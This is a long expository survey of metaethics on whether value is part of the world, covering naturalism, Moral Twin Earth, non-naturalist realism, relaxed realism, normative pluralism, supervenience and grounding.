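Moral words are harder to treat in this way because people explain them by means of one another. They say, for instance, that virtuous traits are good and that there is a reason to pursue what is good. Jackson therefore replaces all the moral words at once. Let M(good, right, wrong) stand for everything that people would say about morality on reflection, shortened here to three moral words. Then, roughly:

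x is good if and only if there are properties g, r and w such that M(g, r, w), and x has g.

The right-hand side contains no moral words, so it would be possible to say what goodness is without using any.

The statements that go into M come from what Jackson calls mature folk morality, which people would reach if they removed the inconsistencies from their current moral views and argued through their disagreements. He can therefore reply to Moore that the question of whether pleasure is good seems open because nobody knows yet what mature folk morality will imply about pleasure.

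Jackson allows that goodness may turn out to be an infinitely long list of alternatives that have nothing simpler in common. He compares it to baldness. No short description covers every arrangement of hair that counts as bald, but some people are bald, and it is usually possible to tell who they are.

Value is then whatever property fills the role, and that property exists whether or not anyone approves of it. But people's eventual opinions determine what the role is. If different groups never converged, their words might pick out different properties, and Jackson concedes that this would lead to relativism. He can only hope that they will converge. The word "mature" is also a problem. If it only means "later", it is hard to see why anyone should care what people will think by then. If it means "reached by a good process", Jackson has used a normative word to explain the normative words.

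### Foot's natural goodness

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot follows Aristotle in starting from things that are good of their kind. Peter Geach had noticed in 1956 that a brown mouse is a brown animal but a large mouse is not a large animal, because "large" means large for a mouse. "Good" often works the same way, so a good tennis player who has children isn't necessarily a good father. If "good" always works this way, Moore was wrong to look for one property that all good things share.

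A thing's kind sets the standard for it. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks live by means of deep, sturdy ones, and a wolf that hunts alone is defective because wolves hunt in packs. Foot thinks that people who lack virtues such as generosity are defective in the same sense. These standards are not averages, since the standard for human beings is 32 teeth even though most adults have fewer.

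For oaks, this kind of value is plainly in the world and stance-independent, since whether a tree has bad roots doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Humans are a harder case, because fighting ideological wars and caring mainly about one's own circle seem as characteristic of people as hunting in packs is of wolves.

Neo-Aristotelians reply that the characteristic human way of life is to act on good reasons, and that there is no good reason to fight such wars. This reply keeps the theory's moral content but gives up much of what made the theory naturalistic. The standard may still be stance-independent, but it now seems to come from practical reason, as Kant thought, instead of from biology. One would also have to know which reasons are good before judging who is flourishing.

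### Whether moral facts explain anything

Naturalists usually say that moral properties have effects. Gilbert Harman, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), argued that people don't need moral facts to explain anything they observe, including their own moral beliefs.

Sayre-McCord explains the challenge with the example of wood. If someone believes a thing is made of wood, a full explanation of her belief will include the wood, because the wood makes the thing look and feel as it does. If it had been plastic, she would probably have believed something else. But if she believes an act is wrong, her upbringing and the act's other features seem enough to explain her belief. It seems she would have held the same belief even if nothing were ever wrong.

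Sturgeon replied that people often use moral facts in explanations. In his example, Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved, and his depravity also explains why people think he was depraved. If he had not been depraved, he would not have done those things, and people would have judged him differently.

A defender of Harman will say that Hitler's hatred, ambition and indifference to suffering explain everything he did, and that the word "depraved" only adds a verdict. Sturgeon can agree that these traits explain what Hitler did, because he thinks depravity consists of traits like these. Similarly, a woman's health consists of the condition of her organs, but she still has energy because she is healthy. This is a good answer if depravity is a natural property, but Harman's defender doubts that it is. Sturgeon has therefore shown that naturalists can consistently give moral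 explanations, but not that anyone else has to accept them.

Moral beliefs about general principles are harder to test against the facts than moral beliefs about particular cases. Sayre-McCord imagines a woman who thinks her salary is unjust because she believes her employer pays others more for the same work. If she found out they earned the same, she would change her mind, so her belief is sensitive to the facts. She also believes that justice requires equal pay for equal work. To test that belief in the same way, one would have to say how the world would be different if justice did not require this, and it is not obvious that anything would be different.

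Some realists reply that moral thought aims to work out what should happen, not to explain what does. That may be right, but naturalists can't rely on this reply alone, because if moral facts explained nothing, it would be much less clear why they should count as facts that science could discover.

### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalists who rely on the comparison with water also need to explain how "good" comes to refer to one natural property rather than another. Boyd answers, roughly, that a word refers to a kind of thing if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with that word approximately true of that kind. The kind then "regulates" the use of the word. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, treat the claim that natural properties regulate the use of moral words as one of three claims that define Cornell realism.

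Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, published in 1975, supports an account of this kind for the word "water". On Twin Earth, the clear liquid that fills the rivers is not H2O but a different substance, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". An inhabitant who says "I have a cup of water" is not mistaken, because her word refers to XYZ. If someone from Earth says that water is H2O and she says that it isn't, they are not contradicting each other.

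Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story in 1991. People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as people on Earth do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act. But a different natural property regulates their use of these words. Suppose that on Earth it is a property described by a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results. On Moral Twin Earth it is one described by a deontological theory, which forbids some acts even when they would have the best results. People on Earth might then say that it is right to kill one person to save five, while people on Moral Twin Earth say that it is not. The argument against Boyd is short:

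- If he is right about reference, "right" means different things on the two planets.
- If it means different things, the two peoples do not contradict each other about the killing.
- But they do seem to contradict each other.
- So he is wrong about how "right" refers.

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons tell a similar story about Martians. They think that if humans and Martians learned each other's languages and began to trade, the two groups would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality.

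The problem may also arise on Earth. Putnam described a disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who thought it morally wrong for the government to spend money on welfare or even on public schools. Both men had thought carefully about the question and knew the relevant facts. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", Boyd's theory would imply that even they did not really disagree, and Boyd's realism would have turned into relativism.

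A naturalist could abandon Boyd's theory of reference and define moral words by their roles, as Jackson does. Horgan and Timmons doubt that this will work either, because the moral statements that nobody disputes, such as "people ought not to do what is wrong", are too uninformative to identify one natural property.

Pekka Väyrynen mentions two standard replies in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Naturalists can try to explain away the intuition that the two peoples disagree, or they can offer a different account of moral language. Jorn Sonderholm took the first approach in 2013, arguing that the intuition is unreliable. Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

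Naturalists who take the second course sometimes suggest that words tend to refer to properties that mark deep divisions in the world. If rightness is such a property, both peoples refer to it, so they do disagree, and at least one of them is mistaken about it. But this reply requires the natural world to contain a moral property so prominent that a whole people could refer to it while being systematically wrong about which acts have it.

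### Talking past each other

Boyd accepted that the two peoples talk past each other but denied that this matters. Clarke-Doane (2026) quotes him in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* as saying that what each community investigates would still be independent of its theories and beliefs.

Timothy Williamson, best known for his work on logic, language and knowledge, works this reply out in detail in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021). He collected and expanded his writings on value in *Good as Usual* (2025), where he argues that values resemble other features of reality and that people can know and describe them in similar ways.

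Williamson is arguing against Sharon Street, who considered two communities that use the word "good" for different natural properties, N and N*, because their attitudes differ. Street argued that a theory allowing this is not genuinely realist, because no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is better. Williamson repeats her complaint word for word about "water" on Earth and Twin Earth. The complaint still applies, but nobody concludes that it is up to us whether water is H2O. People determine what the word "water" refers to, but not the chemistry of the substance. Similarly, if people swapped the meanings of "2" and "3", the formula "E = mc²" would express a falsehood, but the laws of physics would not change.

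Williamson calls values of this kind parochial, meaning that they interest only some creatures. When a leopard chases an impala, the leopard regards a catch as good and the impala regards it as bad. Neither is mistaken, because each is concerned with its own needs. But what will nourish a leopard is a matter of fact.

Naturalists can use this reply, although Williamson is neutral about naturalism. He thinks properties are the same if, necessarily, the same things have them. If torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, then torturing them for fun and wrongly torturing them for fun are one property with two descriptions. In his view, the distinction between moral and non-moral applies to descriptions rather than properties.

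The problem with the reply is clearer in the case of slavery. Suppose that a slaveholding people's word "good" has always referred to a property that slavery has. When they say "slavery is good", they say something true, and foreign abolitionists who say "slavery is not good" do not contradict them. Williamson can insist that slavery is not good in the abolitionists' sense and that this does not depend on anyone's attitudes. That satisfies the definition of robust realism, but many people who hoped realism was true hoped it would mean that the slaveholders were wrong. Williamson leaves open how far moral thinkers can remove local biases from morality, as physicists gradually did from their picture of the world.

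### Whether a natural fact can tell anyone what to do

Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson that many moral claims are true independently of minds. He even thinks this kind of realism is "cheap". But he doubts that it gives people what they wanted from realism, which was an answer to the question of what to do.

He imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the facts about what she ought to do and what she "ought-twin" to do, where "ought-twin" stands for the inhabitants' own word. She ought to kill one person to save five, but she ought-twin not to. She must still decide which set of facts to follow. It doesn't help to say that she ought to do what she ought to do, because it is equally true that she ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. It also doesn't help if one of the two properties marks a deeper division in nature. Matti Eklund imagines two communities that use "tasty"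 for different foods, one of which happens to like foods containing a certain chemical element. That community's word may pick out the more natural property, but this doesn't give its members better taste.

Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact can settle what to do, and that only something like an intention can. He directs this argument at everyone who thinks that moral claims state facts, so it applies equally to non-natural facts. His standard may also be too high, because a fact may be a reason to act without settling what to do. A person who knows that the house is on fire still has to decide to leave, even though the fire may be an excellent reason for leaving.

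Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and David Enoch object to naturalism in particular on the ground that natural facts describe how the world is, whereas moral facts concern what matters and what people have reason to do. Enoch says the two are just too different for moral facts to be natural facts. Mark Schroeder replies that they would seem different even if naturalism were true, because definitions connect moral words with one another but not with words for natural properties. Enoch thinks a separate realm of moral facts would better explain why those connections are missing.

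Schroeder also tries to say which natural property a reason is. Roughly, a person has a reason to do something if doing it would help satisfy one of her desires. If every other moral notion can be explained in terms of reasons, then moral facts are natural facts that still bear on how people should act.

Railton denies that moral facts must give everybody a reason to act. He discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can say, "Yes, my attitude is unjust", and add, "But what is that to me?" He accepts that justice exists, just as wealth and power do, and he takes account of it in his schemes, but he doesn't care about it. Most people do care, because justice serves many of their ends, and Railton thinks this may be enough to justify their concern with it. Joyce thinks it isn't enough. In his view, a fact that gave some people no reason to act would not be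 a moral fact, so if there are only natural facts, there may be no moral facts.

These answers do little to show that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people. If Railton is right, torture is wrong but Caligula may have no reason to stop. If Schroeder is right, Caligula has a reason to stop only if stopping would promote something he wants. Foot would call him a defective human being, but he could ask why he should care. Some realists are sure that he has a categorical reason to stop, one that applies to him whatever he wants. If they also think that no natural fact could supply this reason, they have to accept Moore's conclusion, even if they reject his argument.

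## Value as a non-natural property

Realists who accept Moore's conclusion that goodness is not a natural property are called non-naturalists. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that Moore had refuted naturalism but found his alternative unbelievable, so they gave up on objective value. Non-naturalism has since recovered. In a review of Erik Wielenberg's *Robust Ethics* (2014), Terence Cuneo says that non-naturalism has become the liveliest research programme in metaethics, which no one would have predicted twenty-five years earlier.

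### What "non-natural" adds

The simplest definition says that natural properties are the ones the sciences investigate, and non-natural properties are the rest. Michael Ridge objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* that this makes a property's status depend on what scientists happen to study. Changing "investigate" to "could investigate" would require explaining what makes a property fit for science, and that explanation would be the real definition.

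Ridge lists eight ways in which philosophers have distinguished natural from non-natural properties. One counts a property as natural if it has causal powers, another if people can know about it only through experience, and a third if it explains resemblances, such as why a black cat is more like a white cat than like a black dog. Moore suggested in 1903 that natural properties can exist in time by themselves. C. D. Broad objected that it is hard to see how a penny's brownness and roundness could do that, and Moore eventually withdrew the suggestion.

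Another approach is to say that moral properties are not identical with properties of any other kind. Leary (2021), in *What is Non-Naturalism?*, argues that this is either trivial or uninformative. If "any other kind" means non-moral properties, nobody could disagree, since no property is both moral and non-moral. If it means properties that people can pick out in non-moral words, the claim is obviously false, because someone thinking about rightness can call it "the property I'm thinking about". A non-naturalist could list the other kinds (natural, supernatural and so on), but would still have to explain what makes a property belong to one of them. For example, it isn't obvious whether the property defined by Jackson's infinitely long list of alternatives would be natural just because every item on the list is.

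The view Russ Shafer-Landau defended in 2003 is hard to classify. He thinks that descriptive properties make up moral properties as clay makes up a statue. The statue is made only of clay but is not identical with it, since squashing would destroy the statue but not the clay. Shafer-Landau calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks that moral properties are not identical with descriptive ones. Other philosophers define non-naturalism as the claim that non-moral facts do not fully ground moral facts, and by that definition he seems to be a naturalist. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found his position less radical than it sounds and close to those of Railton and Jackson.

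Leary thinks the best definition of non-naturalism appeals to essence, or what it is to be a given thing. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use a definition of this kind in *The Moral Universe* (2024), calling a theory non-naturalist if it implies that normativity is an ineliminable part of the essence of at least some moral properties. If non-naturalists are right, nobody can say what it is to be wrong without mentioning something normative, such as what people ought to do or have reason to do, whereas a chemist can say what it is to be water without mentioning anything of the kind. On this view, scientists could describe every wrong act in full without saying what its wrongness is.

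This definition captures what non-naturalists care about, but it may draw the line with naturalism in the wrong place. Sturgeon might count as a non-naturalist because he thinks that goodness is just goodness, even though he considers it as natural as health. Ridge warns against treating "irreducible" as another word for "non-natural", since the basic properties of physics are presumably irreducible too. Leary aims only to capture the non-naturalists' concerns, and allows that the two sides may have been talking past each other since Moore.

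### Non-natural does not mean supernatural

Non-naturalists reject the view that being wrong is the same as being forbidden by God, even though a believer who holds it can agree that no science studies wrongness. Moore thought that philosophers who identified goodness with something in a "supersensible reality" had made the same mistake as those who identified it with pleasure. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), non-naturalists generally agree with him and put moral properties in a category of their own.

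Wielenberg argues that robust realism without God is at least as plausible as any theistic version. He criticises Robert Adams's view that moral obligations come from God's commands. Adams also thinks that a command creates an obligation only for people who recognise that it comes from a legitimate authority. Wielenberg points out that reasonable non-believers do not recognise this, so they would have no moral obligations.

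Cuneo, who is attracted to both theism and robust realism, thinks Wielenberg overlooks theism's main advantage, which is that it may explain why moral reasons outweigh self-interest. If God is supremely good and wrongdoing puts people at odds with God, they have an overwhelming reason to avoid it. Non-naturalists cannot simply reply that there are moral reasons to act morally, because every system of rules supplies its own kind of reasons, and the Mafia's rules supply Mafia reasons. They need to show either that moral reasons have a special authority or that morality does not need it.

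Another worry is that nobody has any cause to care about a property so remote from ordinary life. Someone who pulls a child out of a pond cares about the child, not about non-natural properties. *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* answers this well by distinguishing the reason to act from the non-natural property. The reason to stop torturing a prisoner is his pain, and the non-natural property only marks the pain as a reason.

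### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Harman's challenge, that nobody needs moral facts to explain what they observe, is especially awkward for non-naturalists, who usually think that moral facts have no effects. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch replies that people may need such facts for something other than explanation. His argument, which Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, set out in detail, is roughly this:

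1. People are justified in believing in things they cannot observe, such as electrons, if their best explanations need those things.
2. They are justified because explaining the world is a project that no one can rationally opt out of.
3. Nobody can rationally opt out of deliberating about what to do, either.
4. People who deliberate commit themselves to there being normative truths that do not depend on them.
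5. So people are justified in believing in such truths.

Enoch contrasts deliberating with picking. A shopper who takes one of twenty identical tins of soup just picks. A woman who deliberates about whether to report a colleague's fraud thinks there is an answer and that she might get it wrong. In Enoch's words, she is "trying to discover, not create" it.

The obvious objection is that needing something to be true is not evidence that it is. A gambler may need to believe that he will win. Enoch answers with an idea he developed with Joshua Schechter. Some ways of forming beliefs, such as memory and inference to the best explanation, are so basic that nobody can independently justify relying on them. Nobody can justify inference to the *worst* explanation either, but using it would be foolish. Enoch thinks the good methods differ because people need them for projects they cannot rationally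 give up. This does not justify the gambler's belief, because he could stop gambling.

The parallel between explaining and deliberating may be weaker than Enoch needs. People try to explain things in order to find out what the world is like, so it makes sense to trust their best explanations. They deliberate in order to act, and an assumption could be essential to that purpose and still be false.

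Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, tentatively objects that Enoch's argument may be circular. To justify belief in normative facts, Enoch relies on the claim that deliberation is rationally non-optional, which is itself a normative claim. Faraci finds this striking because Enoch has criticised philosophers who derive morality from the demands of agency for being unable to explain why anyone ought to be an agent. Enoch could instead say that people are psychologically unable to stop deliberating, but then it would be less clear why they are justified in believing what deliberation requires.

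Björnsson and Francén Olinder focus on what deliberation commits people to. The woman thinking about the fraud might ask herself which course would cause the least suffering. She would be trying to discover the answer, and could get it wrong, but the answer would be a natural fact. Enoch says that only a normative truth can answer the normative question of what she should do. His critics ask why she has to put her question in normative terms. They add that a non-cognitivist can accept that there are normative truths, in the minimalist's thin sense of "true".

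Enoch accepts that non-cognitivists can say this, but thinks that deliberation loses much of its appeal for anyone who believes the answers depend on attitudes. The critics reply that the woman's standard is "cause the least suffering", with no condition that she care about suffering. Only her use of this standard depends on her attitudes, and that would be just as true if the standard were non-natural.

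Enoch has a separate argument against the idea that morality depends on attitudes. If one friend wants to play tennis and the other wants to go to the cinema, neither should insist on their choice, and they might toss a coin. Suppose instead that two researchers are planning an experiment on animals. One wants a method that avoids suffering. The other prefers a slightly cheaper method that causes a great deal of it, because he thinks animal suffering doesn't matter. The first researcher should not agree to toss a coin, just as someone who knows which wire to cut to defuse a bomb should not. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements are not clashes of preference.

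Björnsson and Francén Olinder think non-cognitivists can explain the difference. Moral attitudes may exist largely to help people cooperate when their preferences clash. If so, treating a moral attitude as just one more preference would defeat that purpose. This explanation seems at least as good as Enoch's, though it doesn't show that his is wrong.

Even if all these replies fail, naturalists can accept most of Enoch's argument. Faraci imagines a naturalist who agrees that deliberation requires normative truths and that people should stand firm on moral questions. She disagrees with Enoch only when he says that normative facts are just too different from natural ones, an intuition she doesn't share. Enoch proposes to compare theories by their "plausibility points", and if she does so, his book may leave her more confident in naturalism than before. Enoch says he wishes he had more to say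 against naturalism.

### The unseen moral order

Bengson and colleagues try to say what moral facts are, not only that people need them. They begin with the thought that there is "an unseen order to the universe, moral in character". In their view, this order does not guarantee that justice will win, and people can ignore it, but it gives everyone reasons to act, including those who despise morality.

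Bengson and colleagues' explanation relies on essences. Torturing innocent people for fun is illegal in most countries, but it could have been legal and still been the same kind of act. They think its wrongness, unlike its illegality, is part of what this kind of act is. When Caligula tortures someone for fun, he acts wrongly because of what such torture is and because he is doing it. This explanation doesn't involve anyone's attitudes, and on that basis they argue that moral facts are stance-independent.

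Bengson and colleagues also explain why Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people. Some things, such as a person's well-being, have moral worth, and people can treat them in ways that do or do not befit that worth. Torture is an unbefitting way to treat someone's well-being. They think this gives Caligula a reason that is both categorical and weighty, whatever he enjoys.

The claim about essences is open to doubt. Torturing someone for fun seems to consist in inflicting severe pain on a person in order to enjoy it. This description does not mention wrongness, and it is not obvious that anything is missing. Even Moore thought that a complete description of a thing could leave out its goodness. Bengson and colleagues have to say that a description of torture that omits its wrongness leaves out part of what torture is. They say they aim to construct the best version of their theory, and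 they draw no conclusion about whether it is better than its rivals.

### The moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau had already defended part of this theory in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014). The fixed points are moral claims, such as that it is wrong to slaughter people for recreation, and that there is some moral reason to help those in distress when helping is easy and requires very little sacrifice. They argued that a set of norms without these claims would not be a morality, and concluded that the claims are conceptual truths, like the claim that unmarried men are bachelors.

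This was meant to let non-naturalists assume less. Suppose that Fred slaughters someone for recreation. That is a natural fact, and if the concepts alone make it true that recreational slaughter is wrong, nothing more is needed to make it true that Fred acted wrongly. Non-naturalists would not need non-natural facts. They would need only moral concepts that are not equivalent to any natural ones, and almost all philosophers accept that there are such concepts.

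If the moral fixed points are conceptual truths, error theorists must either have an inadequate grasp of moral concepts or fail to see what those concepts imply. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, think that error theorists understand the concepts fully. They imagine a Christian who believes that no faith counts as Christianity unless it includes the claim that God rewards benevolence. Even if he is right about Christianity, it is not a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because it is not a conceptual truth that God exists. The concepts guarantee at most that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. In the same way, moral concepts guarantee at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong, and an error theorist can agree with that.

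"Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no such "if", because being a bachelor takes nothing more than being an unmarried man. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that wrongness is similar, and that a world containing recreational slaughter needs nothing more to contain wrongness. Evers and Streumer answer with an "anti-moralist", who replaces the concept of wrongness with another concept, avoiding acts that fall under it and blaming people who commit them. He considers it a conceptual truth that this concept applies to *stopping* people from slaughtering others for recreation. If concepts and natural facts are enough to make Fred's act wrong, they seem to be enough to make the anti-moralist's claims true as well. Traditional non-naturalists can say that acts really have the property of wrongness and do not have the anti-moralist's property. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can't say this if they do without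 non-natural facts.

The objection seems to succeed against the claim about concepts, which *The Moral Universe* retains. It is weaker against the claim about the essences of acts, because that claim is about torture itself, not anyone's concept of it. But a person who understands moral concepts can also deny that wrongness is part of what torture is, so appealing to essences will not persuade an error theorist who isn't already inclined to believe in them.

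### Relaxed realism

Some non-naturalists think this metaphysics is unnecessary. *Anything but Quiet* (Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh, 2021) discusses three of them, the "quietist" or "relaxed" realists Parfit, Scanlon and John Skorupski. Parfit and Scanlon believe in irreducibly normative truths but deny that these truths add anything to the world.

They take mathematics as their model. There is a prime number between eight and twelve, and there would have been one even if nobody had ever learned to count. Few people think they must find the number eleven somewhere in the universe before they can believe this. Mathematicians settle the question by mathematical reasoning, and Scanlon thinks people can likewise settle whether there is a reason to help a stranger by thinking about reasons. The answer does not conflict with science because, as he and Enoch both point out, no scientific theory includes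 the claim that nothing exists beyond what it describes.

A relaxed realist would probably tell Hare that his second world, the one without objective values, is impossible, because truths about value can't be annihilated any more than prime numbers can. If so, value is not built into the fabric of the world. Slavery is wrong, and would be wrong whatever anyone thought, but this truth does not describe a part of the world that could have been missing.

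Bengson and colleagues think that any view of this kind must "leave something crucial unexplained", because relaxed realists who reject metaphysical explanations cannot say why the basic moral principles are true, how moral facts are connected to the rest of reality, or why there are moral features of certain kinds. Scanlon could reply that he can still give ordinary moral explanations, such as that torture is wrong because of what it does to people, and that every explanation leaves something unexplained. Faraci reports that Enoch, a robust realist, also concedes that some basic connections between moral and natural properties have no explanation. Bengson and colleagues do try to explain such things, so they can make the objection more fairly than Enoch could. But it counts against Scanlon only if the essences they appeal to explain more than his principles do.

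### Rival sets of norms

The comparison with mathematics creates another problem. Some philosophers think that every consistent mathematical theory is true of its own objects. On this view, there are lines that obey Euclid's parallel postulate and other line-like things that do not, so there is no need to ask which geometry is the true one. Clarke-Doane asks what would happen if ethics were like this and every consistent set of norms were true of its own properties. He answers, as he does about Moral Twin Earth, that the facts would not settle what to do. He concludes in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* that realism and objectivity, which most philosophers conflate, are in tension.

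Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, thinks there is a real problem here but that Clarke-Doane has misstated it. The existence of other properties that resemble being what one ought to do is not enough to create the problem. For example, Eklund defines "ought+", which is just like "ought" except that it never applies to helping someone across the street on a Thursday. No one who learned about this property would stop helping people across the street on Thursdays. Adding that the rival properties are non-natural does not help, because a person who heard that several non-natural properties resemble rightness could reasonably say that she was interested only in rightness.

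Eklund thinks a serious rival to our concept "ought" must have the same role in people's lives. He imagines a community whose concept, "ought*", guides deliberation exactly as ours does but applies to different acts. As with Clarke-Doane's "ought" and "ought-twin", each community can truly say, in its own terms, that its concept is the one to use. There seems to be a further question about which concept to use, but it is hard to ask, because asking it in normative words assumes one community's concept and asking it in other words makes it a different question. Unlike Moral Twin Earth, this example does not depend on whether the two communities contradict each other, since they could understand each other perfectly and still face the question.

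The problem looks particularly bad for relaxed realists. Enoch and Tristram McPherson objected that Scanlon cannot explain what is special about reasons as opposed to "schmeasons", which favour different acts. He cannot say that the world contains reasons but no schmeasons, because he does not think that reasons are an addition to the world. Eklund agrees that this is an important problem for Scanlon, but doubts that only relaxed realists face it, because the rival properties may well exist on any reasonable metaphysical view. He thinks that non-realists face it too. If they say that moral judgements express decisions about "what to do", someone can ask about a rival notion, "what to do*". The problem is therefore a poor reason to prefer non-realism. It is mainly a problem for what Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that the question of which normative concepts to use has a mind-independent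 answer.

An ardent realist could reply that a word's role in deliberation determines what it refers to. Two communities whose words had the same role would then be talking about the same property, so there could be no "ought*" that shared the role of "ought" but referred to a different property. McPherson argues in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* that ardent realists can answer Eklund without any special theory of how words refer.

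In *The Inconsistency of a Normative Pluriverse*, Seungsoo Lee (2025) goes further and argues that the rivals are impossible. Eklund and Clarke-Doane rely on the idea that, for all anyone knows, there are ought-like facts in addition to the facts about what people ought to do. Lee thinks this idea is inconsistent, mainly because of a constraint on what counts as an ought-like fact. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact is ought-like only if it settles what to do. If one fact settles that the woman should report her colleague's fraud, no other fact can settle that she should keep quiet, so a fact that favoured keeping quiet would not be ought-like.

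If Lee is right, the facts about what people ought to do have no rivals of the same kind. This may not remove Eklund's worry, because he also considers a community whose normative concepts are so foreign that none of them is an alternative to "ought" in particular. These concepts still guide the community's members, but to different acts. English speakers could truly say that the concepts are not ought-like, but the members might not see that as a reason to give them up.

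## Value as a moral law

People who think that value is part of the world may have in mind moral laws rather than a property such as goodness. These laws would apply to acts much as the law of gravity applies to stones. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg quote W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that the moral order is "just as much part of the fundamental nature of the universe" as the structure that geometry and arithmetic describe.

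A moral law could hold even when nothing in the universe was good or bad. Before there were people, nobody had wrongly broken a promise, but a moral law against breaking promises might still have held, just as the law of gravity might hold in a universe with only one body in it.

Nobody can observe moral laws directly. The main argument for believing in them is that they would explain a pattern in the moral facts that almost everyone accepts.

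### No moral difference without another difference

Supervenience is the principle that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement involved the same sum, method, betrayal of trust and consequences, it seems that it could not be right. Gideon Rosen rejects the standard version of the principle but has called it "the least controversial thesis in metaethics", a label that *Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024) repeats.

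Fogal and Risberg give the standard version, strong supervenience, as a formula:

(∀F in M)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in N)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M is the family of moral properties, and F is any property in it.
- N is the family of natural properties, and G is a property in it, possibly a very complicated one.
- x and y are particular things, such as acts or people, and "Fx" means that x has the property F.
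- ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", → means "if ... then" and & means "and".
- □ means "it is metaphysically necessary that", or in other words, that what follows holds in every way the world could have been.

Let x be the embezzlement and F be wrongness. According to the formula, the embezzlement has some natural property G, and nothing could have G without being wrong. Specifying G may take a full description of the crime.

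The box (□) means that one moral standard applies in all possible worlds. Without it, the formula only compares things within a single possible world. There could then be "utilitarian" worlds, in which acts are right when they maximise happiness, and "Kantian" worlds, in which acts are right when they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative. Each world would be consistent, but an act that was right in one might have an exact natural duplicate that was wrong in another.

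The word "natural" is harder to defend. If there could be gods, two situations might be alike in every natural respect but differ morally because of something the gods did. We could say "non-moral" instead, but some philosophers might object to that too. If goodness is pleasantness, and pleasantness is a basic feature of reality, two situations could differ only in how pleasant they are, and so only morally. If we allow any difference to count, the principle becomes trivial. Nobody has found a wording that satisfies everyone, but it is still just as hard to believe that the second embezzlement could be right.

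### Why the connection is puzzling

Naturalists can explain supervenience easily. If wrongness is a natural property, two acts with the same natural properties will both have it or both lack it.

Non-naturalists think that wrongness is distinct from every natural property, and distinct things can usually exist apart. Hume held that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, relies on a weaker version of this idea, that a theory loses credibility if it has to accept such connections without explanation. He argues that non-naturalists have to do this, because they cannot explain why embezzlement is wrong in every possible world when wrongness is so unlike it.

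Simon Blackburn raised a related puzzle about moral concepts. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" knows that two acts that are exactly alike must be equally wrong. But a person can understand the word without knowing which natural features make an act wrong, as Moore's open questions suggest. So the concepts allow a world in which every embezzlement of a certain kind is wrong and a world in which none is, but not a world in which some are wrong and others exactly like them are not. The puzzle is why the concepts rule out only the mixed world.

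Blackburn's own explanation is that moral judgement exists to coordinate what people do, and it could not do this if people judged identical cases differently. This explains the pattern for a non-cognitivist, but Fogal and Risberg object that it leaves out part of what first interested philosophers in supervenience, the idea that a thing's other features make it good. Hare wrote in 1952 that if two things differ in goodness, some further difference must "make one good and the other not". Fogal and Risberg think that naturalists who identify rightness with a natural property have a similar difficulty. If rightness just is maximising happiness, it is hard to see how an act could be right *because* it maximises happiness, since nothing explains itself.

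### What makes a broken promise wrong

Philosophers now call this kind of making "grounding", a non-causal way of explaining one fact by another. There are two ways to explain why a crimson barn is red. The painter caused it to be red, and its being crimson grounds its being red. Supervenience cannot provide this kind of explanation, because everything supervenes on itself. No two barns could differ in colour without differing in colour, but this does not explain why either barn has the colour it does.

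Rosen (2010), in *Metaphysical Dependence*, defended talk of grounding as meaningful by ordinary standards and possibly useful, against some philosophers who had dismissed it as obscure. Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, points out that people use the idea whenever they say something like "He can't legally vote because he's only eight years old". Socrates was also asking about grounding when he asked Euthyphro whether acts are pious because the gods love them.

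Suppose that Anna promised to drive her neighbour to the airport and stayed in bed instead. An explanation of why this was wrong seems to have three parts:

- Natural fact: by staying in bed, Anna broke a promise.
- Principle: breaking a promise is wrong.
- Moral fact: it was wrong of Anna to stay in bed.

Ross would have called the act only *prima facie* wrong, because something more important, such as a medical emergency, could have justified breaking the promise. This does not affect the main dispute, which is about the principle's role. The principle may only summarise many cases like Anna's, it may be a law that helps to make her act wrong, or it may follow from what it is to break a promise or to be wrong. If it is only a summary, the universe contains no moral laws in Ross's sense.

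### Principles as summaries

Berker thinks the broken promise makes Anna's act wrong without the principle playing any part. The same is true of other broken promises, and the principle summarizes what these cases have in common. Some philosophers, called Humeans, have a similar view of the laws of nature. They think the law of gravity describes how bodies move but does not make them move that way. But Berker's summaries contain more than Humean ones, because they state which facts *make* acts wrong, not only which features occur together.

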